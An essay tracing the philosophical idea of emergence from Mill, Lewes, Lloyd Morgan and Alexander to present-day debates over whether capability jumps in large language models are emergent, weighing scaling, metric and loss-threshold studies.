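# Lloyd Morgan's emergent evolution and the idea of emergence in large language models

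## What Lloyd Morgan and Alexander meant by emergence

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next piece of a passage. By making these predictions one after another, it can write, answer questions and do arithmetic. Scaling means training a model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more data or more computation. Loss measures the model's prediction error, which training reduces. Loss tends to fall smoothly with scale, but success at a particular task may stay near zero through several model sizes and then rise sharply at the next. This sharp rise is a capability jump. Since 2022, researchers have used "emergent" for abilities that appear as models grow. A century earlier, philosophers in Britain had made the word a technical term for novelty in nature that nobody could have predicted, which raises the historical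 question of how much of their meaning the newer use kept.

Those philosophers belong to British emergentism, a tradition running from John Stuart Mill and George Henry Lewes to Samuel Alexander, Conwy Lloyd Morgan and C. D. Broad. It holds that some properties of wholes are new relative to their parts. Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936) studied under the biologist Thomas Huxley, spent most of his career at Bristol and did early experimental work on animal behaviour. He devoted himself to philosophy only after he retired, as The Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Conwy Lloyd Morgan* recounts. Alexander (1859–1938) came to Oxford from Australia and held the chair of philosophy at Manchester. Lloyd Morgan was lecturing on "emergence" by 1912, and Alexander took the word from him, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Alexander*. Lloyd Morgan in turn built his own system largely by commenting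 on Alexander's.

### Mill's chemistry and Lewes's word

Mill described the idea before it was called emergence, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). In mechanics, if one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. Each cause has its full effect, so anyone who knows the separate effects can add them up without doing the experiment. Chemical combinations don't follow this rule. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead. Mill called the new laws that apply to such combinations "heteropathic". He thought they were the exception in nature, and noted that even a chemical compound or a living body keeps some additive properties, since its weight always equals the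 sum of its elements' weights.

Mill also considered a case in which nothing new is added and the cause only increases in quantity. In his example, a certain quantity of heat makes a body expand, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it. These effects differ in kind, so there is no ratio between them and the quantities of heat.

Lewes introduced the noun "emergent" a generation later in *Resultants and Emergents*, a passage of his *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875). For Lewes, a resultant is an effect in which one can trace each component's contribution, because the components are of one kind and share a measure. Adding heat to heat, for example, gives more heat. An emergent arises when unlike things act together, and it is neither their sum nor their difference. As an example, he asked who could have discerned nitric acid in nitrogen and oxygen before trying the experiment.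 Few people used the word for the next forty years or so.

Neither Lewes nor Mill thought the unpredictability had to last. Lewes hoped that a mathematical formula would some day express the hidden process by which the gases become water, and wrote that "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". He even allowed that every real effect is strictly an emergent, since nobody ever knows all the factors exactly, so the label depends largely on the state of knowledge. Mill was firmer in holding that adding up the separate actions of the ingredients will never give the action of a living body. But he expected chemists to find constant relations between the properties of elements and those of their compounds, which would let them predict a compound before making it. Lloyd Morgan, who credited both men, summarised them as dividing predictable properties from "new and unpredictable" ones.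 He left out their view that the unpredictability might be temporary, and the doctrine named after his book is stricter than theirs.

### Lloyd Morgan's argument from levels

Lloyd Morgan's *Emergent Evolution* (1923) contains the Gifford Lectures he gave at St Andrews in 1922. The first, *Emergence*, uses the example of carbon and sulphur, which combine to form carbon disulphide. The compound's weight is the sum of its components' weights, so a chemist could have predicted it before any of the compound existed. Lloyd Morgan called properties like this resultants. Some of the compound's other properties are quite unlike those of carbon or sulphur, and he held that nobody could have predicted these, which he called emergents, before seeing an instance. A chemist who has seen them once can predict that they will appear again under similar conditions, because emergents obey uniform causation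 just as resultants do.

Lloyd Morgan anticipated an objection. People learn from experience that weights add up, so resultants, like emergents, cannot be known before experience, and the contrast between the two seems to disappear. He replied by imagining three levels of natural events, A, B and C, which can stand for matter, life and mind. Events at B stand in a kind of relation that does not occur at A, and events at C stand in a further kind that occurs at neither A nor B. An observer at B, even with all the experience available there, could not predict the characters of C, because they express a relation that does not yet exist. An observer at A could not predict the characters of B for the same reason. So if life is an emergent and not merely a sum of physical and chemical contributions, even the fullest knowledge of physics and chemistry would not have enabled anyone to predict it.

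That proviso is Lloyd Morgan's own, and it is important because the argument shows at most that a new kind of relation could not be foreseen from the level below. It does not show that life, mind or carbon disulphide really brings in a new kind of relation. For that claim he offered little beyond the judgement that it seems so on the evidence, and he called it the hypothesis that emergent evolution accepts.

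For Lloyd Morgan, an emergent step is a "critical turning-point", a change of direction in a continuous line of events rather than a sudden leap across a gap. Emergents always come with resultants, which supply an unbroken quantitative change underneath, though resultants can occur alone. His best illustration comes from the atomic physics of his day. The chemical elements seemed to differ by the addition of one electron at a time, filling an inner orbit up to eight and then starting a wider one. Each addition is a plain increment, yet elements at corresponding places in successive orbits resemble one another and form families. Lloyd Morgan suggested that this family character expresses a specific way in which the parts are related, beyond their number.

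### Involution, dependence and the quarrel with vital forces

Two technical terms describe how the levels fit together once they exist. The first, involution, means that events at a higher level require events at the levels below, but not the reverse. Conscious events require physiological events, which in turn require physical and chemical ones. Officially, Lloyd Morgan meant only this when he called one level higher than another.

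Lloyd Morgan held that a higher level involves the lower one, but that events at the lower level also depend on the higher one, taking a different course when it is present. For example, a person cannot think reflectively unless perception has supplied something to think about, so thought involves perception. But in a person who does think reflectively, thought guides how perception proceeds. Without reflective thought, action becomes impulsive, and without life, events in the body become merely physical. Lloyd Morgan called a relation "effective" when its presence produces a change that would not otherwise happen. Later philosophers have discussed much the same claim as downward causation. It is the boldest part of his scheme because it gives the emergent level causal influence over the level below.

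Lloyd Morgan accepted that evolution produces novelty but rejected vitalism, which a reader in 1923 would have suspected him of holding. The German biologist Hans Driesch had argued that a non-material directing agent, an "entelechy", guides the growth of organisms, and the French philosopher Henri Bergson had attributed the novelty in evolution to an *élan vital*, or vital impulse. If the special character of organisms calls for vitalism, Lloyd Morgan asked, why not also "crystalism" for crystals and "atomism" for atoms? He preferred the word "relatedness" to "force" because readers of science tend to take "force" to mean an agency that makes things happen. He thought a physicist who mentions the force of cohesion means only that certain entities in certain relations undergo certain changes.

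Lloyd Morgan was equally hostile to mechanism, which he defined narrowly. A mechanical interpretation, in his sense, deals only with resultants, which are "calculable by algebraical summation". On that definition, a mechanist must treat a chemical compound as a complicated mixture and an organism as a regrouping of chemical events. Few self-described mechanists would accept so strict a definition. A clock is more than the sum of its wheels because their arrangement matters, and nobody thinks clocks refute mechanism. Lloyd Morgan's objection applies to this wider view of mechanism only if "a new kind of relatedness" means more than a new arrangement whose consequences follow from the laws of the parts. He plainly meant more than that, but his opening lecture gives no test for telling the two apart in a given case, except the failure to predict.

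If neither summation nor a vital agent explains an emergent quality, it can only be accepted. Alexander (1920), in *The Order of Qualities*, a chapter of *Space, Time, and Deity*, wrote that an emergent quality is something to accept "with the 'natural piety' of the investigator". He took the phrase "natural piety" from Wordsworth and offered it as a gentler way of speaking about the compulsion of brute fact. It means taking an emergent quality as a fact that has no further explanation. Lloyd Morgan repeats the phrase throughout his first lecture, though he held the attitude long before he had a name for it. In the preface to *Emergent Evolution*, he remembers suggesting to Huxley, some fifty years earlier, that scholastic philosophers wanted an explanation for things which a scientist may simply have to accept as the evidence presents them.

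### Alexander's order of qualities

Alexander based his account of emergence on space-time, which he equated with pure motion and considered the stuff of everything. In his view, motions form groups, and a group that reaches a certain kind of complexity has a quality that motions of the lower level lack. The levels are, roughly in order, motion, matter with its mass and energy, matter with "secondary" qualities such as colour and taste, life, and mind, with deity next above mind. Alexander acknowledged that this list was rough. He suspected that chemical matter might deserve its own level and that unknown levels lie between bare motion and matter, but he left both questions to scientists.

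Within a page or two, Alexander makes two statements that look incompatible. He says that a new quality, together with the group of processes it belongs to, is "expressible without residue" in terms of the processes of the level below, and that the existence of such qualities "admits no explanation". If a description of the lower-level processes leaves nothing out, it is hard to see what remains to be explained.

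The statements are compatible because they answer different questions. Alexander's account of what a living thing consists of and how it works is entirely physical and chemical, provided that one knows the "constellation", the particular way in which the processes fit together. He held that the quality is identical with the constellation and does not merely accompany it. A conscious process is a nervous process of a certain complexity, and the redness of a thing is a certain movement in the thing. But knowing the processes does not explain why this constellation should have this quality, or any quality, and one learns that it does by observation.

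Alexander made the same argument against Driesch. Experimenters had separated the cells of an early embryo and found that a single cell could develop into a complete animal of half the normal size. Driesch inferred that something non-material must be guiding the growth. Alexander replied that the ability to grow this way is simply a feature of matter at this level of complexity, and that postulating a guide only names the difference between living and lifeless things. He thought a confusion over the word "mechanical" had misled people. It can mean "behaving as lifeless matter does" or "behaving as its structure determines". He held that organisms are mechanical in the second sense, and concluded that "if we could secure the right sort of machine it would be an organism". Lloyd Morgan never puts it so plainly. He insists that the doctrine of emergence does not interpret life in terms of physics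 and chemistry, whereas Alexander calls life "resoluble without residue" into physical and chemical processes. Alexander believed they generally agreed and cited Lloyd Morgan in support, but their emphasis is very different.

### What the perfect calculator could not know

Alexander explains the limits of prediction most clearly at the end of *The Order of Qualities*, where he discusses an intellect imagined by the French mathematician Laplace. This intellect knows the entire state of the universe at one moment and calculates its whole future. Alexander accepts that such a calculator could work out the position and motion of everything at any later time, given either the state of the world at one instant and the law of its change, or its state at a certain number of instants. But the calculator could not say which qualities those motions would carry "unless he lived to observe them".

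Alexander's *Freedom* (1920), a later chapter of the same book, gives examples of what the calculator can and cannot predict. It can predict that this morning vibrations of a certain rate will strike a certain very complicated group of motions, but not that Alexander will see the green of his garden, unless it already knows what green is and what life and mind are. A calculator that existed when the solar system was a nebula would never predict "you and me", though it might predict the groups of movements that go by those names. An observer in eighteenth-century France with enough knowledge could have computed every bodily movement of the coming revolution without knowing that the movements meant, to the people making them, a new idea of democratic freedom.

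Everything in these examples has determinate causes. Alexander held that determinism and unpredictability are compatible, and that after the event an observer can see how the conditions determined the outcome. In his view, a being at one level cannot predict the quality of the next, but he left open whether it could predict new forms at levels below its own. He thought the recurring pattern of properties among the chemical elements might point to "some calculable order of forms".

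The ignorance he describes is therefore quite narrow. It covers what a configuration is like but not where anything will be. His best case for it is an experiment in which a person who is shown blue in one eye and red in the other may see purple. An onlooker might calculate the joint nervous process exactly and still not know that it amounts to seeing purple, unless he knew that already. The argument rests on a distinction between "enjoying" a mental process, which is Alexander's word for living through it, and "contemplating" it from outside as an object. This is reasonable for minds, but it is less obvious that matter or life has an inside that a perfect onlooker would miss. Alexander could extend the argument to them only because he believed that every level has some element that stands to it as mind stands to body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Alexander* records the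 complaint that he explained emergence everywhere by analogy with mind and body, as though that relation were unproblematic.

Lloyd Morgan's doctrine of dependence seems to set a different limit on prediction. If physical events run a different course once life is present, then a calculator using only the laws of lifeless matter would get the movements wrong as well as miss the qualities. He does not draw this conclusion in his first lecture, but it is hard to avoid on a natural reading of the text. Lloyd Morgan would then disagree with Alexander, who thought a complete physics could forecast behaviour.

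### Where the two part company

Lloyd Morgan and Alexander acknowledged some of their differences. Alexander writes of new qualities, while Lloyd Morgan prefers "new relatedness", meaning terms and their relations taken together. On his account, a new kind of relatedness supervenes at each new level. A quality expresses the relations within an entity, while what he calls a property expresses its relations to other things. This lets him discuss how higher entities act on their surroundings, and it makes the emergent look more like a form of organisation than something added to it.

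They also disagree about what lies at the lowest level. Lloyd Morgan found no evidence that space-time exists apart from physical events, and he noticed that his own test could not settle whether it has any effect. The test compares what happens when a relation is present with what happens when it is absent, and spatial and temporal relations are never absent. He started instead from physical events. Even the independent existence of a physical world seemed to him beyond strict proof, so he accepted it "under acknowledgment", as a belief that goes further than the evidence without contradicting it. He accepted in the same way that every physical system, down to the atom, has a psychical side. In his view, this psychical side was always there and so did not emerge, although mind as a distinct quality emerged late.

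Alexander held that a *nisus*, or striving, runs through space-time and carries it upwards from level to level. In Alexander's *Deity and God* (1920), deity is whatever quality comes next. Mind was deity for creatures that were merely alive. Human beings cannot know what deity is for them, because they would have to possess the quality to know it. For Alexander, the God who exists is the whole universe in its tendency towards deity, not a being who actually has that quality. The nature of the nisus has never been clear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two readings, in which the nisus is either just the motion of space-time or an extra principle that organises motion into higher forms. The second reading would fit poorly with Alexander's rejection of entelechies.

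Lloyd Morgan says Alexander held that deity has already emerged in some human beings. This does not match Alexander's own chapter, and Lloyd Morgan seems to have read his own view into Alexander's. Lloyd Morgan thought the striving towards deity might follow one central line of advance and culminate in one unique person, and he saw nothing in a naturalistic account of evolution to rule that out.

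Lloyd Morgan also asked what makes emergents emerge, a question that Alexander thought had no answer beyond the fact that they do. He traced involution downwards to a physical world and dependence upwards to God, the directive Activity on which the whole course of evolution finally depends. He accepted both as beyond proof but contradicted by no evidence. In his view, God does not intervene at the origin of life or mind. Divine activity shows itself equally in every atom and organism, and it supplements the scientific account without changing it. Lloyd Morgan therefore accepted emergence with natural piety as a scientist, but explained it philosophically as the work of God.

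## How writers on language models draw on the emergentists

Writers on language models rarely go back to Lloyd Morgan or Alexander. Of six texts considered here, one names both philosophers, one starts with Lewes then skips to the 1970s, three trace the idea to an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and one repeats Alexander's language without giving a source. A short search for essays on language models that cite *Emergent Evolution*, *Space, Time, and Deity* or "natural piety" found none, though such essays may well exist. Six texts are too few to represent a literature of thousands of papers, but they include an account by two researchers who helped write the 2022 paper that gave "emergence" its present use in the field, and that account leads back to Anderson.

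### From "More Is Different" to emergent abilities

In "More Is Different", published in *Science* in 1972, Anderson argued against the belief that anyone who knew the fundamental laws could work upwards from them to everything else. He wrote that nobody can understand a large collection of particles just by extrapolating from the behaviour of a few, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". His levels run from particle physics through chemistry and biology to psychology and the social sciences, much like Alexander's order of qualities. Alexander asked investigators to accept a new quality as a fact, but Anderson had a physical explanation for at least some of the new properties, which gave investigators something to calculate. In what physicists call symmetry breaking, a large system settles into a state with less symmetry than the laws governing its parts. For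 example, the atoms in a magnet line up in one direction, although the laws are the same in every direction.

The physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) notes in *Emergence*, a long review of the idea across the sciences, that Anderson's essay does not contain the word "emergence". Anderson seems to have picked it up from biologists. After his Nobel Prize in 1977 he received many invitations to speak outside physics, and he first used the term in print in 1981. The biologists could have taken it from Lloyd Morgan, who wrote about evolution, but McKenzie offers no evidence of where they got it.

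Another physicist, John Hopfield, brought the word into computing in 1982 with a paper on neural networks that has "emergent collective computational abilities" in its title. He showed how a network of simple units could store memories and recover a whole memory from a damaged part, although no single unit holds a memory. He took the mathematics from the study of disordered magnets, a field in which Anderson had worked.

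Writers began applying the term to large language models much more recently. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists several papers from 2021 that already called sudden changes in large models emergent. The link to Anderson came through Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, who said in a blog post early in 2022 that "More Is Different" had inspired him. He defined emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". Later that year Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, cited both Steinhardt and Anderson in their paper "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models". They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and it "is present in larger models".

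Wei and one of his co-authors, Rishi Bommasani, explained the idea to general readers in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) and credited Anderson's essay with popularising emergence. Their examples are arithmetic, college-level exam questions and working out which meaning of a word a writer intended. On all of these, models did no better than chance until training computation passed a certain point, and then did much better. They also counted some ways of using a model as emergent, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, this made smaller models perform worse and began to help substantially only at about 10<sup>22</sup> training operations. Four years later, according to McKenzie, more than 5,500 works had cited the paper.

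Lloyd Morgan compared a whole with its parts, asking whether someone who knew carbon and sulphur could have foreseen carbon disulphide. Wei and colleagues instead compared a large whole with a smaller one of the same kind, asking whether someone who had tested a small model could have foreseen what a large one would do. The closest parallel in the British tradition is Mill's example of heat, where more of the same cause produces effects of a different kind. But McKenzie traces the formula about quantity turning into quality to the German philosopher Hegel, whose "law" to that effect Friedrich Engels later promoted as part of Marxism. Anderson credits the idea to Marx near the end of his essay.

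### One word, two meanings

CSET separates two uses of "emergence" that people discussing language models often confuse. The older one comes from the study of complex systems. In this sense, a system shows emergence if its behavior is hard to predict from its parts, as with ant colonies or market prices. Neural networks fit this definition. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts a network's initially random numbers, but they don't enter facts such as that apples grow on trees. Researchers learn what the model can do only after training it, so its abilities are "discovered, not designed". On this use, every ability of every neural network, large or small, is emergent.

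Wei and colleagues used the word only for abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Their one-sentence definition mentions neither condition, as CSET points out, although the rest of their paper relies on both. Taken literally, the definition would also cover an ability that improves gradually until it is good enough to notice. CSET compares this to professional basketball players, who have abilities they lacked at the age of five. But in the public discussion of their paper, which the Czech philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) quotes in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Wei and colleagues said that abilities that "arise smoothly" with scale are not emergent.

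A survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found the same split. It treats the definition by Wei and colleagues as the most common in academic work, and contrasts it with what it calls a tacit consensus in the media, which counts any capability as emergent if it develops implicitly while a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Suppose that nobody trained a model to translate, but its translations get steadily better with every increase in size. That ability would be emergent in the media's sense but not in Wei's. If engineers trained models directly on sums, and the models began to get them right only at a certain size, the ability would be emergent in Wei's sense but not in the media's.

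In a talk, *A sanity check on emergent properties*, Anna Rogers, who works on language technology, considered a stricter definition, in which an emergent property is something a model does beyond its training data, without explicit training for it. She thinks nobody has established that such properties exist, and that researchers do not yet have a method for finding out. She may be right, but that would not contradict Wei and colleagues, whose definition does not depend on what was in the training data.

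The ambiguity has had effects outside research. In the complex-systems sense, saying that a model has emergent abilities is almost trivial, since it means only that nobody programmed them in. It sounds alarming, though, to someone who has heard that emergent abilities arrive without warning. CSET cites a *60 Minutes* report that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills", which no scientific definition of emergence has implied. Some writers also distinguish large language models from earlier ones by their emergent abilities. This is circular when combined with the 2022 definition, under which an ability is emergent because only large models have it.

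Both meanings differ from Lloyd Morgan's. The complex-systems use keeps his contrast between a whole and its parts but requires only that prediction be difficult. Wei and colleagues kept the surprise at a first instance but left out the contrast between whole and parts. His doctrine is closest to what philosophers now call strong emergence, which is novelty that nobody could deduce, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. CSET mentions strong emergence in a footnote and says, without giving an argument, that it certainly does not apply to deep learning.

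### Lewes and the British school

Berti and colleagues begin with Lewes. They date his coinage of "emergence" to 1877, two years after *Resultants and Emergents*. The passage they present as the earliest definition of emergence does not really define it. In it, Lewes describes each stage of evolution as "at once an emergence and a continuance" and says that the stages cannot change places, but he does not mention the contrast with resultants, on which his 1875 account depends. The survey then moves to Anderson, 95 years later, and from him to Hopfield and Wei. Its history omits Lloyd Morgan, Alexander and Broad, who turned Lewes's word into a doctrine. The survey's preferred test of emergence comes from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), *Large Language Models and Emergence*, who also invoke Anderson's "more is different".

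McKenzie does name the three philosophers, in one sentence of a short history near the end of a review more than 140 pages long. He credits them with starting extensive discussions of emergence, particularly about consciousness and biological evolution, but cites a 2019 chapter by the philosopher Brian McLaughlin instead of any of their own books. McLaughlin's earlier paper on the rise and fall of British emergentism (1992) has been by far the most influential history of the school, but Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, argue that the evidence goes against some of its central claims.

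McKenzie names the school, but this does not affect the review's discussion of language models, which comes earlier and relies on Anderson, Hopfield, Wei and the survey by Berti and colleagues. McKenzie also defines emergence differently from the emergentists, calling a property emergent if the individual parts do not have it, whether or not it is also unpredictable. McKenzie does not find it remarkable that new abilities in language models came as a surprise, since physicists have found most new states of matter by luck, in systems they understand much better than anyone understands a language model.

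### Emergentist ideas without the emergentists

Of the writers who start from Anderson, Friesen (2026) has the subject closest to Lloyd Morgan's. *Why Intelligence Doesn't Grow — It Appears* came out of a dinner conversation with the biologist Richard Dawkins and compares the evolution of nervous systems with the growth of language models. Friesen sees a staircase in both, with long stretches of slow accumulation and then a short interval in which new behaviour becomes possible. At each step, the components stay the same but their relations change, and nothing supernatural happens.

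Lloyd Morgan said much the same to the vitalists, with the same emphasis on relations. Yet Friesen doesn't mention him, Alexander or Lewes in the essay or its 27 notes. Friesen cites Anderson for the general idea, along with later work on networks and tipping points by Stuart Kauffman and others. There is no reason to suspect unacknowledged borrowing, since anyone who thinks that evolution produces real novelty, and who does not want to postulate a vital force, has little else to appeal to but the arrangement of the parts. Friesen also departs from the emergentists by looking for a structural reason why such thresholds occur, a question they would have left alone out of natural piety.

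Havlík, unlike the others, matches Alexander in wording as well as in idea. In a paper arguing that the abilities of language models are truly emergent, he writes that emergent phenomena have the status of "brute empirical facts". He says that higher qualities emerge from a lower level of existence, which grounds them, but do not belong to that level, and that they make up "a new order of existence and its special laws of behaviour". Alexander wrote in 1920 that the higher quality emerges from the lower level of existence and has its roots there, but does not belong to that level, and makes whatever possesses it "a new order of existent with its special laws of behaviour". His next sentence includes the phrase "the compulsion of brute empirical fact".

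Havlík's sequence of phrases probably derives from Alexander's, but he may have found it in a later writer on emergence rather than in *Space, Time, and Deity* itself, since such writers often quote the passage. He puts "brute empirical facts" in quotation marks without giving a source, and the only work he cites in the passage is his own 2022 book on emergence. His reference list contains nothing by Alexander, Lloyd Morgan, Lewes, Mill or Broad. It also omits Anderson, which is unusual for a paper on this subject.

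In borrowing Alexander's wording, Havlík changes its sense by keeping the reference to brute facts but leaving out "natural piety", the gentler phrase that Alexander preferred. Unlike Alexander, he also treats emergence as open to explanation, and in most of his paper he looks for its sources in the complicated dynamics of neural networks.

Havlík also uses Laplace's calculator, but takes it from the philosopher Mark Bedau, whose 1997 article introduced the term "weak emergence". Weak emergence is novelty that follows from the parts and their rules but that people can discover only by running or simulating the system. Bedau's examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that change state step by step according to simple rules. Even a perfect calculator would have to go through the steps to learn what pattern results, and Havlík hypothesizes that something similar may hold for the training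 of neural networks. Unlike Alexander's calculator, which would still be missing the qualities, Bedau's has the whole answer once it has gone through the steps.

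## The case that capability jumps are emergent in Lloyd Morgan's sense

Havlík comes closest to arguing that capability jumps are emergent in Lloyd Morgan's sense, but neither he nor the researchers who measured the jumps mention Lloyd Morgan. The comparison with *Emergent Evolution* therefore applies Lloyd Morgan's terms to findings that the researchers reported for other reasons.

The clearest example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. The model with 6 billion parameters got about 1% of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The models make a good test case because they differed mainly in size. Loss, by contrast, follows a power law, as Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, so each doubling of a model's size cuts the removable part of the loss by the same fraction. Deep Ganguli and colleagues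 (2022), whom Havlík quotes, observed that models are predictable in general but that performance on a specific task "can sometimes emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale".

Lloyd Morgan held that continuous resultants underlie every emergent, and this pattern seems to fit his account well. Loss is a plausible resultant because it averages the model's errors over many small predictions, and success at addition would then be the emergent. Someone who had tested only the two smaller models would have had little reason to expect the largest to score 80%. Once one family of models had learned to add, researchers could expect later ones to do the same, just as a chemist who has seen carbon disulphide can predict its properties the next time.

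### Abilities of the whole network

Havlík argues separately for something a rising curve cannot show, that an ability belongs to the whole network rather than to its parts. He starts from a single artificial neuron, which adds up its weighted input signals and passes on a signal that depends on the total. This process is well understood. A network that has learned to recognise cats can recognise them in new pictures, but no single neuron or layer has this ability, which is spread across all the weights. Havlík claims that no analytical method leads from a full description of the neurons to the abilities of the network, or from the abilities back to the neurons.

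Havlík's main reason is that networks are nonlinear. If each layer only added up weighted inputs, the whole network would be equivalent to a single layer that did the same. Real networks have a nonlinear step between layers, which they need in order to learn complicated patterns. Training is also extremely sensitive to the initial weights. Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021) in which changing one initial weight by about a ten-billionth had as much effect as choosing new values for all of them.

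The point about layers is relevant because Lloyd Morgan defined mechanism narrowly, as covering only what addition can explain. A purely linear network would be mechanical in this sense, and all its behavior would be resultant. A language model is not mechanical in this sense, but neither is a clock, so the test is easy to pass.

Havlík also answers an objection from Lu and colleagues (2024), who argued that supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. He replies that a prompt reaches the network as a pattern of activity in its input neurons, which doesn't separate instructions from content, so the network as a whole still produces whatever follows. Lloyd Morgan could have accepted this reply. An ability that appears only with the right prompt looks like what he called a property, since it concerns the model's relations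 to something outside it.

Havlík sometimes says that deriving the abilities from the neurons is impossible in practice and sometimes that it is impossible in principle, but his evidence supports only the first. Sensitivity to starting conditions makes a network hard to predict, as it does the weather, but it doesn't make the network's behaviour independent of its parts. Havlík himself says that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic. Nobody has a shortcut for working out its answer to a sum, but anyone with the weights and enough time could do it neuron by neuron.

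### Does the measure create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps come from how researchers score answers. Arithmetic tests usually give no credit for a nearly right answer. If an answer has four digits and errors in the digits are independent, the chance of getting all four right is the per-digit accuracy raised to the fourth power. As per-digit accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct answers rises from about 0.06 to 0.41 to 0.81. Small tests exaggerate the effect, since a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred sums.

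On the same assumptions, GPT-3 scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. Between the two larger models, which differ thirteenfold in size, the score rises tenfold but per-digit accuracy less than doubles. The assumptions are crude, because some three-digit sums have three-digit answers and a missed carry can make more than one digit wrong. Still, the scores are compatible with gradual improvement in per-digit accuracy.

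A jump of this kind is a resultant by Lloyd Morgan's test, because anyone who knows the accuracy for each digit can calculate the score for whole answers before marking any of them. The calculation multiplies the accuracies instead of adding them, but taking logarithms turns it into the kind of sum he had in mind.

Smoothness alone does not refute Lloyd Morgan, however, because he took an emergent step to be a change of direction, not a gap. Schaeffer and colleagues objected to the claim that abilities arrive suddenly and unpredictably, which is essential to Wei and colleagues' use of "emergent" but not to his. But this also means that an abrupt curve doesn't support Lloyd Morgan, so his defenders need evidence that something in the model changed direction. Havlík replies to Schaeffer and colleagues that a different measure would not alter the fact that the model has acquired the ability,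 and that the steepness of a curve should not decide what is emergent. He is right, but he then can't use the jump as evidence, and his case depends on the argument about the whole network.

Berti and colleagues say that several tasks still show jumps under continuous measures, including modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and French-to-English translation. They also doubt the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for emergence across BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Four models of increasing size with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a score of 8.5, too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

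Experiments in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. The models were tested on sums of a different length from those in training and scored on a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single piece of the answer. They still fell into two clusters, which suggests that some had learned a general method and others had not, with few in between, and that chance influenced which did. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation of the model. But these two measures describe the text a model writes, not its success at a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of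 such abilities as contested.

### A threshold in loss

The best evidence for a change of direction is in Du, Zeng and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than thirty models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss instead of size, small and large models fell on the same curve. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which test exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually.

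Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous measures on the two exam benchmarks. The probability that models assigned to the correct option also began to improve only past the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, started to improve earlier. This gives Schaeffer and colleagues little support, because no model did better before the threshold than if it had given each of four options a probability of a quarter, which yields a score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The early improvement presumably came from models becoming less confident in wrong answers. The multiple-choice format does not explain the flat stretch either, because scores on a reading test with a similar format rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect that the exam questions were harder.

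They also show why a threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training data, loss depends on the number of parameters N according to the formula

L(N) = L<sub>∞</sub> + (N<sub>0</sub>/N)<sup>α</sup>

where L<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N<sub>0</sub> and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If a task starts to improve when loss falls below some value η, it starts to improve when N passes N<sub>0</sub>(η − L<sub>∞</sub>)<sup>−1/α</sup>. Loss falls smoothly throughout, yet there is a definite size at which the ability begins.

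This is the closest match to what Lloyd Morgan called a "critical turning-point", because the line changes direction without a break. Nobody could have predicted the bend's position from the flat stretch before it, but once Du and colleagues had found it, it held for models of other sizes, as one would expect from Lloyd Morgan's belief in uniform causation. The figure of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the software splits text into pieces, so it does not carry over to models that differ in either. A flat score shows only that the test registered no progress, and the early fall in the Brier score is a sign that something was already changing.

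### What forecasters can foresee

AI forecasters have had some success predicting what models will do, but mostly for abilities they already know about. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and then uses that rating to predict its benchmark scores. Du and colleagues mention a method by Hu and colleagues (2023) that measures success finely enough to detect abilities that ordinary scoring would round down to zero.

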